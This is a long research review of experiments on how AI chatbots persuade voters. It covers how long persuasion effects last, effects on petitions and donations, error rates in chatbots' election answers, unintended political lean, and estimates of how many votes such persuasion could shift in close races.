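Fan and colleagues' tutorial seems more likely to have made people cautious in general than better at telling good requests from bad ones. The share of people who gave anything to the charity was lower after the tutorial, as it was for the other two requests. Among people who paid, those who had taken the tutorial gave more on average to the charity than the video group ($72 compared with $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 compared with $61). This could mean the tutorial made people more selective, but the averages leave out everyone who refused, and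 the tutorial may have changed who refused.

Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in overall trust in AI after their warnings. They estimated a fall of 0.8 points on a 100-point scale, with an interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7. This is reassuring about people's willingness to use AI for other things. But the experiments did not compare accurate arguments with inaccurate ones, and they leave open how warnings affect persuasion for good causes.

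A warning that made people doubt every claim equally would weaken about four accurate claims for each false one, because about 81% of the claims that Hackenburg and colleagues checked in the *Science* study were accurate. People are poor at spotting a chatbot's false claims, so they would probably struggle to doubt only those.

Still, discounting accurate information can be sensible. A campaign's chatbot can mislead voters with only true statements if it leaves out everything that helps the rival. A voter who knows the facts were chosen to favor one candidate should be persuaded less than one who thinks they are a fair sample. Warnings should be judged by whether they bring people closer to the view they would reach after hearing both sides, which none of these experiments measured.

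### Voters dislike AI outreach but don't refuse it

Warnings and labels may also affect what voters think of the campaign. In *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026), the same two researchers, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, asked 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK to imagine that a campaign wanted to talk to them about an issue they cared about. The campaign always took the opposite position to theirs. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would talk to them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

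The table shows how far each change moved people's answers on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Chatbot instead of human: US, UK | Persuading instead of informing: US, UK |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | 0.02, −0.03 | −0.18, −0.23 |
| Acceptability | −0.58, −0.55 | −0.50, −0.57 |
| Expected benefit | −0.44, −0.31 | −0.30, −0.31 |
| Threat to freedom of opinion | 0.19, 0.27 | 0.87, 0.79 |
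| Wish to avoid future campaign contact | 0.38, 0.50 | 0.42, 0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | 0.55, 0.48 | 0.38, 0.40 |

Using a chatbot worsened five of the six outcomes in both countries but had no detectable effect on willingness to take part. An openly persuasive aim reduced willingness only slightly, and the reduction was not significant in the US. Average willingness was already a little below the middle of the scale, and stated willingness is a poor guide to what people would do when a message arrived.

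Objections to chatbots and to persuasion did not reinforce each other, although the researchers had expected them to. In the UK, a chatbot added less harm on several measures when the campaign was already trying to persuade people. People who saw AI as risky reacted more strongly against the chatbot, especially in how they viewed the organisation and how much they wanted to avoid future campaigns.

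The live experiment in July had a similar result for disclosing persuasive intent. People who saw the chatbot's instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it, while the AI label alone had no such effect. Disclosing its aims may therefore make a campaign less persuasive and hurt its reputation, which gives it a strong reason to disclose only what the law requires.

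Not everyone disliked chatbots. British participants who usually avoid political conversations were relatively more willing to talk to a chatbot than to a human. The American data showed a similar pattern, but it was not statistically significant. Chatbots could therefore appeal to some people who would never talk to a canvasser.

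## Do the effects last, and do they reach behaviour?

Most of a chatbot's effect on opinions fades, but some can last for months. In the longest follow-up so far, about a seventh of the effect remained after a median of ten months. Chatbots can also get people to sign petitions and give small sums to charity, although the approach that changes opinions most is not the one that prompts the most action. No published study seems to have checked whether an LLM's arguments changed whether or how people voted.

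### How researchers measure what is left

Persistence is the share of the immediate effect still present at a later follow-up. The simplest way to measure it is to survey everyone again and compare the randomly assigned groups. If the chatbot group was ten points above the neutral group at first and is four points above it a month later, persistence is 40%.

Many participants don't return for follow-up surveys, which makes it difficult to tell whether effects last. In the experiments on partisan news by Baum and colleagues, between 38% and 61% of participants completed the final survey. Those who return may also be unrepresentative. In *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026), an experiment on political dialogue with AI, women and Republicans were more likely than other participants to drop out between sessions.

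Dropout distorts follow-up results most when different kinds of people leave each group. Suppose a chatbot's effect has vanished, and in both groups half the people rate a policy 30 and half rate it 70, so both averages should be 50. If the chatbot annoyed a fifth of the people at 30 so much that they ignore the follow-up, the average among those left in the chatbot group is 52.2, which looks like a lasting effect of about two points. Researchers can correct for this imbalance if they have everyone's first rating, but they can't tell whether the effect faded faster among the people who left.

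### What remains after a month

For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again one month after their conversations with GPT-4o. They found that 36% of the immediate effect remained in the part of the experiment that covered ten policy questions, and 42% remained in the part that covered hundreds.

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, found that effects faded more slowly. They randomly assigned 5,198 people to an unrelated video, a three-minute video of a teacher who supported in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants, or a chatbot that argued for the same policy. Five weeks later, 3,412 of them answered the questions again. By then, 57% of the chatbot's effect remained, as did 56% of the teacher video's effect.

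The effects of other media fade at broadly similar rates. In one of Baum and colleagues' experiments, people who watched an MSNBC clip wanted to break up 0.49 more technology companies, on average, than people who watched a cookery clip. A week later the difference was 0.23. They also cite a 2018 study of newspaper opinion pieces, whose effects halved within ten days and then held steady for up to a month.

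The usual figure for the US candidate experiment, that about a third of the effect lasted more than a month, is less secure. Lin and colleagues got 84% of participants to return, but their main analysis did not compare the two groups. It asked how well each person's movement during the conversation predicted the movement still present at follow-up. If r₀, r₁ and r₂ are a person's ratings before the conversation, just after it and at follow-up, they fitted

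r₂ − r₀ = a + b(r₁ − r₀) + c·r₀

and treated b as the persistence. For candidate preference, b was 0.34, with an interval of 0.23 to 0.44. It fell to 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original opinion.

This method can show a lasting effect even when the chatbot persuaded nobody. Suppose a voter whose settled rating of a candidate is 60 happens to mark 55 in the first survey, then 60 after the conversation and 60 again a month later. This would be counted as a five-point shift that lasted in full, although the chatbot did nothing. Adjusting for the first rating barely helps. If there were no persuasion, and any two of a person's three ratings had a correlation of 0.9, b would still be about 0.47 (0.9 ÷ 1.9). Lin and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, but they assumed that the first two ratings contained no random error, so the problem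 could not appear.

Comparing the randomly assigned groups again at follow-up avoids this. The gap in candidate preference between the groups assigned to opposing bots was then 26% of its original size and not statistically significant. For stated votes, the gap in support for Harris was 3.0 percentage points (interval 0.4 to 5.5), almost as large as it was initially, while the gap for Trump was close to zero. Given the policy experiments, about a third of the effect may well last, but the US data can't establish that.

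### What remains after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with participants in their contests between AI and human persuaders. Of about 4,000 participants in the policy experiments, 2,782 rated the same policies again five to ten months after their conversations. The table shows the results alongside those from the five-week study. Its immediate effects are based on a slightly different group of people than the effects reported earlier, because Hackenburg and colleagues recalculated them using only the conversations they could follow up.

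| Persuader | Delay | Immediate effect | Later effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 5 weeks | 0.36 on a 5-point scale | 0.21 | 57% |
| Human video | 5 weeks | 0.35 on a 5-point scale | 0.20 | 56% |
| AI | 5–10 months | 12.9 points out of 100 | 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3) | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 5–10 months | 7.3 points out of 100 | 0.4 (−1.1 to 1.9) | 5% |

Only the AI's effect was still detectable at the follow-up, and its lead over the humans had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. Return rates did not differ between people who had talked to an AI and those who had talked to a human, and the lead held up after correcting for dropout. However, the researchers had not publicly registered a plan for the follow-up beforehand.

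We can't conclude that AI persuasion lasts longer than human persuasion, because the interval for the human effect reaches 1.9 points, or 26% of the original effect, so the humans could have kept a larger share than the AI did. But there is no sign that the AI's effect fades faster. The elaboration likelihood model would predict faster fading if the long, rapid messages had left people little time to think.

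The fading also seems to slow over time. If an effect lost 60% of its size every month, roughly the loss in the first month of the *Science* study, only 1% would remain after five months. The remaining 14% suggests that most of the loss comes early and that a small part of the effect is fairly stable. This inference is rough because it combines two studies with different models and issues, and the interval around the 14% runs from about 3% to 26%.

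For a campaign, whether the effect lasts a few weeks matters much more than whether it lasts ten months. A conversation in October could still have close to half of its effect on election day in November, if persuasion about candidates fades at the same rate as persuasion about policies and the voter hears nothing from the other side in between.

### Were participants only being polite?

The effect that remained after ten months is evidence that participants weren't merely telling researchers what they wanted to hear. Someone who had raised a rating out of politeness would have to remember which answer the researchers wanted and still care about giving it. Hackenburg and colleagues make this argument, which is good but limited.

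It covers only the 1.9 points that survived. The other 11 could have disappeared because people forgot what they had heard, met opposing arguments, or were not entirely sincere in their first answer. All three explanations predict the same drop. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) is harder to interpret. Its chatbots changed people's attitudes on the day, but the main effects had gone by the follow-up, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not fully separate a real change of mind from a short-term response to the conversation.

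### Do repeated conversations add up?

A voter could talk to a chatbot many times before an election. If each conversation has an immediate effect E, and a share p of the accumulated effect survives until the next one, the total after n conversations is

E(1 + p + p² + … + pⁿ⁻¹),

which can never exceed E/(1 − p). With an effect of ten points and 40% surviving from month to month, monthly conversations would take a voter to 10, 14 and 15.6 points, but never past 16.7. More frequent conversations would raise the limit, because less fades in between. But the formula assumes that the fifth conversation persuades as well as the first, and by then the voter has probably heard the best arguments. Baum and colleagues cite one study of partisan news in which a second exposure added less than the first, and another that found repetition might add nothing.

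Their own experiment shows how hard this is to test. They randomly gave people an article from Fox News, an article from MSNBC or an article about grocery shopping, and did the same a week later. None of the nine resulting combinations had more than 148 people. The estimated effect of two Fox articles ranged from −4.6 to 5.9 times the effect of one, which is too wide a range to be informative. They calculated that even a simpler version, with one news source and assuming the second article was as effective as the first, would need 11,028 people to complete both rounds. At their dropout rate, that would mean recruiting about 16,500.

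Chatbots should be easier to study because their effects are larger. The Fox article moved opinion by 0.14 standard deviations, whereas a chatbot effect of 12.9 points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 30, is 0.43. The number of people required falls with the square of the effect, so a study would need about 1,200 people instead of 11,028. If only 40% of the first effect remained by the second conversation, it would need about 7,000, which is feasible for teams that have already recruited tens of thousands. For presidential candidates, where each bot moved Americans by about 1.4 points, a study would need roughly 100,000 people even without fading. Measuring opinions before the first conversation would reduce all these numbers considerably.

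No experiment has yet tested whether repeated conversations about the same issue persuade people more than a single conversation does. In Hackenburg and colleagues' contests, people could have several conversations, but each one within a study was about a different issue, and the researchers list repeated conversations among the questions for future work. Carrillo and colleagues' collection of Italian conversations comes closest, since each person kept to one topic and one LLM for all four weeks. But the researchers describe no comparison group that skipped the conversations, and they told the LLM to point out fallacies in the person's arguments, not to win them over to a fixed position. The data can show whether opinions drifted over the month, but not whether the fourth conversation added anything to the third.

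### Signing petitions

Changing an answer on a survey scale takes little effort, so Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether chatbots can get people to act. They ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults, in September 2025 and March 2026. They randomly assigned each person one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear weapons, facial recognition and the voting system. Some then talked for about seven minutes to an LLM that tried to get them to sign the petition, while a comparison group discussed something neutral, such as recycling.

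Afterwards, participants could open the petition's page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation behind it, and click to sign. The researchers counted people as having signed only if they completed every step. The conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. This effect came mainly from people who already supported the petition.

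Politeness is a weaker explanation here than for ratings, because few people would give a campaign group their email address just to please a researcher. Some may have entered a false address, and the researchers presumably could not check because they did not store the details.

The effects on other actions were smaller. In the first experiment, participants gave an extra 4.9% of their study bonus (about 8 pence) to the organisation. They also clicked a button to raise money for it 2.3 more times, out of a possible 100, but that result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

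### The best arguments are not the best calls to action

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the chatbots which changed the most opinions also collected the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in their first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. In the second experiment, which compared eight strategies, it was 0.18.

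These correlations are imprecise because they rest on so few data points. The first is compatible with anything from about −0.5 to 0.55, and the second with anything from −0.6 to almost 0.8. The strategies in the second experiment also had similar effects on signing, from 16.2 to 23.7 points, so chance accounts for a good part of their ranking. Both correlations compare versions of the chatbot, not people, so a person whose opinion shifted may still have been more likely to sign.

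The results for the information strategy, which supplies facts about the issue, are better evidence. This strategy was the most effective of the eight at changing opinions and the least effective at getting signatures (16.2 points, compared with about 20 for the others). Helping people plan when and how to act produced 21.2 points, and letting the LLM mix all the strategies produced 23.7. Similarly, how much people felt they had learned had a correlation of about 0.86 with a version's effect on opinions in both experiments, but about −0.15 with its effect on signing.

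The finding that facts persuade best is based on ratings of policies, so it may be poor advice for a campaign that wants its supporters to act. Still, even the least effective strategy raised signing by 16 points, and a campaign would lose far more by failing to get people into the conversation than by choosing the wrong strategy.

### Giving money

In their last contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues set Claude Opus 4.6 against 18 canvassers from the same fundraising firm as before. The cause was Save the Children, for which the firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. After the conversation, each of the 2,888 participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

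Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7, a difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1). The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, but most of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts. The canvassers had to type, as in the policy contests.

About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. This time, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave to the charity. The estimated difference between them was 1.4 pence, and the interval (−2.2 to 5.0) excludes anything close to the original lead.

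That matters for elections because voters usually have to act days or weeks after a conversation, with nobody there to ask them to, unless they have a postal ballot at hand. People could sign the petition or give the money within a minute of the conversation, while the request was fresh.

### How far this is from a vote

A vote differs from a £1 donation in more than timing. The researchers supplied the pound, and no rival in the conversation was asking for it. Signing a petition takes a minute, while voting can mean registering, travelling and queuing. Voting also involves two decisions, whether to turn out and whom to support. The petition experiments resemble only the first, because getting a sympathiser to sign is mobilisation, and they provide little evidence about whether a chatbot could get a Conservative to vote Labour.

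Texting experiments suggest how much smaller effects on turnout can be. Gold, Rosmarin and colleagues found in *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* that unsolicited texts telling Americans where to vote raised turnout by 0.2 percentage points, at $128 per extra vote. That increase is an average over everyone the campaign texted, including people who never read the message, whereas everyone in the petition experiments had agreed to a conversation.

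The closest thing to a test of whether a chatbot can raise turnout predates modern LLMs. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, studied Resistbot, a political chatbot that reminded users to vote in a 2019 election and gave them polling locations and hours. Turnout rose by 1.8 points, but these people had already chosen to use a political chatbot, and it did not try to change their minds. More recently, Ash, Galletta and Opocher found that a chatbot offering neutral information had no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, though the study relied on self-reports.

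Nobody appears to have matched the participants in an LLM persuasion experiment to official turnout records, or compared votes between places with and without a chatbot campaign. Matching participants to turnout records is feasible in the US, where the records show who voted. Northeastern University (2026) describes a national field experiment that measured the effect of text messages on turnout in the 2018 midterms. Whom people voted for is much harder to check, because enough voters in a precinct would have to talk to the chatbot to shift the precinct's total.

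Effects found in survey experiments do not always appear in real campaigns. During the 2024 presidential election, Thad Kousser and colleagues studied a public information campaign meant to raise conservative Texans' trust in elections. Similar messages had worked well in survey experiments, but the campaign raised neither turnout nor general confidence in elections, according to AAAS's *For sceptical US conservatives, public information campaigns did not increase trust*.

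Campaigns are already using AI without waiting for this evidence. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) found them experimenting with AI texting before the midterms, sometimes to persuade voters. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* reports that a Democratic-aligned group hired a company called Convos to text more than a million voters on behalf of Chris Taylor in Wisconsin's Supreme Court race, which Taylor won by a large margin. Taylor might have won by just as much without the texts. To measure their effect, the group would have had to leave a random share of those voters untexted for comparison.

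## What if voters ask a chatbot for advice?

Voters who ask a chatbot about an election tend to learn something, but there is little evidence so far that neutral advice changes how they vote. The effect is less clear when a chatbot's answers lean to one side without instructions to persuade. In a 2024 experiment, conversations with such chatbots moved voters toward Joe Biden, but a later study detected no effect. Even a very small effect could matter, because far more people use ordinary chatbots than talk to a campaign's bot.

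### How many voters ask

In late September 2026, shortly before the US midterms in November, 21% of American adults had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or ballot issue, according to an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 people (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Only 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for, and 12% to find out how to vote. Some of those who planned to use AI may not have done so.

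The UK figure from two years earlier is similar. In a survey of 2,499 adults around the 2024 general election, 13% of eligible voters said they had asked a chatbot for information relevant to their choice, according to *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives a figure that sounds much lower, but it is a share of conversations rather than people. In a sample of American conversations with Claude from one week in September 2026, users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01%, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of reporting by the broadcaster NPR. If everyone had one conversation a day and one user in ten asked for a recommendation once a year, such requests would make up only about 0.03% of conversations.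 The sampled week also ended more than five weeks before election day, and fewer people were probably asking then than closer to the vote.

Younger voters are more likely to ask a chatbot. In Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 21% of voters under 35 said they would seek election information from one, compared with 8% of those over 65.

Several voters told NPR that they used chatbots for minor races with little news coverage (*People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote*, 2026). Voters know least about the candidates in these races, so a chatbot's answer could influence them more than it would in a presidential race.

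### How often the answers are wrong

The largest test of chatbots' election answers in 2026 covered seven AI services and 63 close races. The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned it, and the researchers took their questions from Google's most common search suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline (Gardner, 2026, *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*). Across all questions, including those about candidates, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error.

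About a third of Claude's answers to voting questions were wrong or out of date, compared with a quarter of Microsoft Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Anthropic objected that the researchers had reached Claude partly through its interface for software developers, where some safeguards may have been inactive. The nonprofit replied that it had compared those answers with ones from Claude's website and found them similar.

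*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) reports a review of 3,000 AI-generated voter guides in which chatbots got basic information wrong at rates of up to 48%. Because 48% is the highest rate rather than the average, it does not contradict the lower figures.

In the nonprofit's test, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no response, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

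A chatbot that gives a voter the wrong deadline can lose a candidate a vote without changing anyone's mind. If the 12% of adults in the AP-NORC poll each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers were misleading, about 0.7% of adults would receive a misleading answer. Most of them would probably still vote, because they would hear the right date elsewhere or vote well before it. The mistakes would change the result only if they affected one side's supporters more than the other's.

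The nonprofit's researchers also asked about common attacks on Democratic candidates in ten races. For these questions, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% of the sources cited to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets to 8.3%. A voter who asks about an accusation may therefore get an answer based on less neutral sources than one who asks about the candidate's policies. The researchers did not test attacks on Republicans in the same way, so it is unclear whether both parties are affected equally.

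### Voters learn more, but do they vote differently?

Despite these errors, chatbots seem to inform people about as well as a search engine. In AISI's randomised trials, 2,858 people in the UK researched immigration, climate change, criminal justice or vaccines with either a chatbot or an internet search. Chatbot users' belief in true claims rose, and their belief in false ones fell, by almost exactly as much as search users' did. This held even when the researchers told the chatbots to be more persuasive.

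*BallotBot*, by Ash, Galletta and Opocher, tested whether better information changes votes. The study recruited 1,463 Californians before the November 2024 election and randomly assigned each person one of three ballot propositions, on the minimum wage, rent control or penalties for theft and drug crimes. Half could read the state's official voter guide on their proposition, and the other half could question BallotBot, a chatbot that drew its answers from the same guide.

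Everyone then took a quiz with their guide or chatbot still open. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, BallotBot users got 89% right and guide readers 76%. BallotBot users were also about half as likely to be very sure of a wrong answer to these questions. A week later, without either source in front of them, the two groups scored the same.

After the election, 913 participants said whether and how they had voted. The table shows how BallotBot users differed from guide readers, with intervals calculated from the published standard errors.

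| Outcome | Guide readers | Difference with BallotBot, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Voted on the proposition | 85% | −0.7 (−5.2 to 3.8) |
| Voted in the presidential election | 93% | −2.3 (−5.8 to 1.2) |
| Yes to a higher minimum wage | 66% | 1.0 (−10.0 to 12.0) |
| Yes to more rent control | 53% | 8.6 (−4.7 to 21.9) |
| Yes to tougher penalties | 53% | 9.0 (−3.3 to 21.3) |

None of these differences is statistically significant, but the last three intervals are so wide that BallotBot could have moved votes by ten points or more. The two largest estimates favour a left-wing measure and a right-wing one, so a consistent political lean wouldn't explain any such effect. The comparison group had the same information in an official guide, so the experiment tests whether a chatbot changes votes more than the guide does, not whether the information itself changes votes.

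The political scientist Semra Sevi and colleagues ran three experiments with nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 who had no party affiliation and might seem easier to sway. Participants could talk to a chatbot about the issues they cared about, and it explained where the parties stood, using party platforms, speeches and voter guides. Knowledge of the parties' positions rose by about 13 percentage points on those issues and four points on others, but party preference and vote intention hardly changed, according to Macdonald (2026), writing for the University of Toronto.

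Sevi suggests American politics is so polarised that young people may not want to align with a party even when they know its positions. She plans to repeat the work in Canada, where she thinks the result might differ.

These results are consistent with the evidence that chatbots persuade by supplying facts. A campaign's chatbot gives facts that favour one side, while a neutral chatbot gives facts that help both. Some voters will find that they agree with the Democrats more than they thought, and others with the Republicans. If 5% of people moved each way, the average would not change, even though one in ten had changed their mind. Averages alone would not show this, so researchers also need to check whether people end up with a party that fits their views.

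### Who would gain from a chatbot's recommendation?

In *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, Atkinson and Saproza (2026) estimated how well a chatbot's advice would match voters with parties. They used survey answers from 6,022 people who had voted in Germany's 2025 federal election. Each person had given their position on taxes, immigration and climate policy on a scale from 1 to 11, and had rated how important each issue was to them from 1 to 5. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then recommended a party for each person based on those answers.

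The researchers scored the match between a voter and a party as

−Σ wᵢ|xᵢ − zᵢ|,

where xᵢ is the voter's position on issue i, zᵢ is the party's position according to political experts, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. A perfect match scores zero. Suppose a voter is at 9 on immigration, with importance 5, and at 4 on taxes, with importance 2. A party at 6 and 4 scores −15, and a party at 8 and 7 scores −11, so the second is the better match even though the voter disagrees with it about taxes.

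In just over half of cases, Gemini recommended a party that matched the person better than the one they had voted for. It recommended the same party in about a third of cases and a worse match in about 12%. The average gain was equivalent to being about 1.5 points closer to one's party on an issue of the highest importance.

The gain was 32% larger for people with the least education than for those with the most, and 43% larger for those least interested in politics than for those most interested. The less educated and less interested probably gained more because their actual votes matched their views less well, which left more room for improvement. Conventional voting advice websites, which compare a user's views with the parties' positions, mostly attract young, educated people who already follow politics. A chatbot that people use every day might reach those who would benefit more.

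But nobody in the study saw Gemini's advice, so these gains are modelled rather than observed in actual votes. People also choose parties for reasons beyond these three issues, such as pensions, party leaders or possible coalition partners, and a vote that looks like a poor match may reflect those reasons. Any method that picks parties mainly by these three issues will tend to beat the actual vote on a score based on the same issues.

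In a stricter test, the researchers compared Gemini with a simple formula that always picks the best match. The two agreed for just under 70% of people. Gemini recommended the far-right AfD more often than the formula did (to 29% of people, compared with 19%) and the left-wing party Die Linke less often (to less than 2%, compared with 5%). Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whom the formula had matched with another party on the right.

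It is also unclear whether Gemini had access to people's actual votes. The paper states that Gemini received only their policy views and priorities, but it also lists their votes among the columns in the uploaded files. If Gemini had the votes, it may have copied some of them, and its advice without them might differ more from how people voted.

### Chatbots that lean without being told to

The best-known evidence that chatbots influence voters unintentionally comes from *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first asked 18 LLMs to choose between Joe Biden and Donald Trump 100 times each. Sixteen chose Biden every time, and the other two chose him in most trials. The models also wrote more about the benefits of Biden's policies than of Trump's. They refused to answer questions about the harms of Biden's policies 36% of the time, compared with 17% for Trump's.

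Potter and colleagues then recruited 935 registered voters and assigned 695 of them to discuss the candidates' policies with Claude 3, Llama 3 or GPT-4. The researchers did not tell the models to persuade anyone. After five exchanges, Biden's lead in the sample had grown from 0.7 to 4.6 points. About 24% of initially neutral participants moved toward Biden, and nearly 20% of Trump's supporters became less supportive of him.

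A 3.9-point increase in the lead is about two points of vote share, roughly the same effect as Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris bot, which was instructed to persuade. It would be surprising if those instructions made no difference. Drift toward the middle of the scale probably does not explain the whole result, because Biden's supporters should have drifted too, but they showed no significant change.

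In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to discuss a policy with an LLM that was either instructed to argue for one side or given no instructions. Across both groups, people moved an average of 3.5 percentage points toward the model's position. The instructed models accounted for all of this shift, moving people more than ten points further than the uninstructed models did. The researchers detected no effect from the uninstructed models, and the interval around that estimate excluded the smallest effect they had said in advance would matter.

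This is stronger evidence than the earlier experiment because the researchers set that threshold before seeing the data. However, Potter and colleagues' models discussed two candidates and clearly favoured one, while Aldahoul and colleagues' models discussed policies, on which their positions may have been less one-sided. Chatbots could therefore still affect candidate choice, although I would not expect the effect of current ones to be as large as the 2024 figures suggest.

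Aldahoul and colleagues found no sign that people who followed the news less, cared less about politics or had less experience with LLMs were easier to persuade. Party was the only trait that clearly mattered. People changed their views less when the model argued against their own party. This result fits motivated reasoning better than the results of the candidate experiments do. Limits on the rating scale would normally produce the opposite pattern.

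It is unclear which way today's chatbots lean politically. Digital Trends describes an analysis in which most answers leaned left, even those from Grok and from Arya, a chatbot marketed to conservatives. The companies say they aim for neutrality. MIT researchers tracking chatbots' election answers think it is too early to draw firm conclusions about bias, Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*.

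An overall score can also hide strong leanings on particular topics. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 LLMs with American politicians, judges and voters, and found that models that looked moderate overall often combined very liberal positions on some topics with very conservative ones on others. Such a chatbot could be strongly one-sided on a ballot measure about one of those topics. The direction of the bias may also depend on the task, since Gemini's voting advice in Germany favoured a far-right party.

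### How a small lean differs from a campaign's bot

A popular chatbot with a lean too small to notice in one conversation could shift the electorate more than a much more persuasive campaign bot, because it would reach more people. Suppose a campaign's bot moves people 1.4 points, as in the US candidate experiment, and reaches 1% of voters. The average shift across the electorate is 0.014 points. If 10% of voters consult a general chatbot that moves them only 0.3 points (an invented figure), the average shift is 0.03 points, about twice as much, though both shifts are tiny.

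If rival campaigns run bots of similar quality, much of their effect cancels out. But a political lean in a popular chatbot pushes all its users the same way, and only another popular chatbot with the opposite lean could offset it. The lean can also affect every race on the ballot at once.

Voters may ignore or distrust a campaign's message, but those who ask a chatbot a question want the answer and have no particular reason to suspect a motive. Warning people that a chatbot may be trying to persuade them reduces its effect, and ordinary chatbots carry no such warning. Some voters ask with the ballot in front of them, so the effect has little time to fade.

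General-purpose chatbots tend to match their advice to the user's views. NPR's reporters tested five chatbots on races in New York while posing as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter. Bot Mutiny reports that all five at first declined to recommend candidates, but four eventually gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative based on their stated preferences. None recommended anyone to the independent. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to elicit such answers and did not reflect how most people use ChatGPT.

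If this pattern is typical, chatbots will mostly strengthen people's existing views, without favouring either side overall. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that voters may come away more confident without having learned much. BallotBot did not make people more confident in their answers overall, but it could draw only on an official guide. Sarah Cen, who worked on a large study of chatbots' answers during the 2024 election, suggests in Fortune (2025) that chatbots should begin with a fairly generic answer, rather than a personalised one, and let the conversation develop from there.

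An unintended political lean is also harder to regulate than a campaign's bot. According to The New Republic, the US Federal Trade Commission has proposed that companies may be committing consumer fraud if they steer chatbots toward "undisclosed ideological objectives". An unintended lean that comes from the training data might not count as an objective.

Measuring such a lean would take a very large experiment. Under the assumptions of the earlier sample-size table, researchers would need about 21,000 people to reliably detect a half-point effect, even if each person gave an initial rating. They would also have to repeat the experiment for each new model, because an update can change the answers that millions of users receive.

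## Can AI persuasion change an election result?

AI persuasion could tip an extremely close election, but nobody has credibly shown that it has. The main obstacle is getting voters to talk to a campaign's chatbot. In the 2026 campaigns with published figures, about one text message in a hundred led to a conversation. General-purpose chatbots reach far more people, but campaigns do not control them.

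### From conversations to votes

A campaign can estimate the votes it would gain from a chatbot as N × r × e × p. Here N is the number of voters, r is the share who talk to it, e is the rise in the candidate's support among them, and p is the share of that rise that lasts until they vote.

Suppose a state has 5 million voters and 2% of them talk to a candidate's chatbot. If the chatbot raises support among those 100,000 people by two percentage points and the whole effect lasts, the candidate gains 2,000 votes, or 0.04% of the total. Two points is realistic for a well-known candidate, since David Rand told Scientific American that the US bots moved people by "a couple of percentage points". The gain falls to about 670 votes if a third of the effect lasts, and to 280 if 14% does, as in the ten-month follow-up of the policy experiments.

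Gaining 2,000 supporters increases the candidate's lead by 2,000 if they would all otherwise have stayed at home, but by 4,000 if they all switched from the main rival. In the US experiment, the pro-Harris bot added 2.1 points to Harris's support and took 0.8 from Trump's. At that ratio, the lead would grow by about 2,800.

The table applies the same assumptions (2% of voters talk to an AI, and support rises by two points) to four close American races. Votes cast are approximate.

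| Race | Votes cast | Winning margin | Gain if all the effect lasts | If a third lasts | If 14% lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington governor, 2004 | 2.8 million | 129 | 1,120 | 370 | 160 |
| Minnesota senator, 2008 | 2.9 million | 312 | 1,160 | 390 | 160 |
| Florida, president, 2000 | 6.0 million | 537 | 2,400 | 800 | 340 |
| Georgia, president, 2020 | 5.0 million | 11,779 | 2,000 | 670 | 280 |

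A chatbot for the losing side could have reversed the first three results if voters had talked to it within about a month of the election. Georgia's 2020 race was also very close by ordinary standards, but a chatbot could not realistically have reversed it. About 12% of voters would have had to talk to the chatbot just before voting, or 6% if every vote it gained came from the main rival.

A campaign can't know that its race will end like Florida's. Suppose it expects to finish anywhere from five points behind to five points ahead, with every margin equally likely. Shifting the margin 0.04 points in its favor then has a one in 250 chance of changing the result. A party that did the same in 250 similarly competitive races could expect to win one more.

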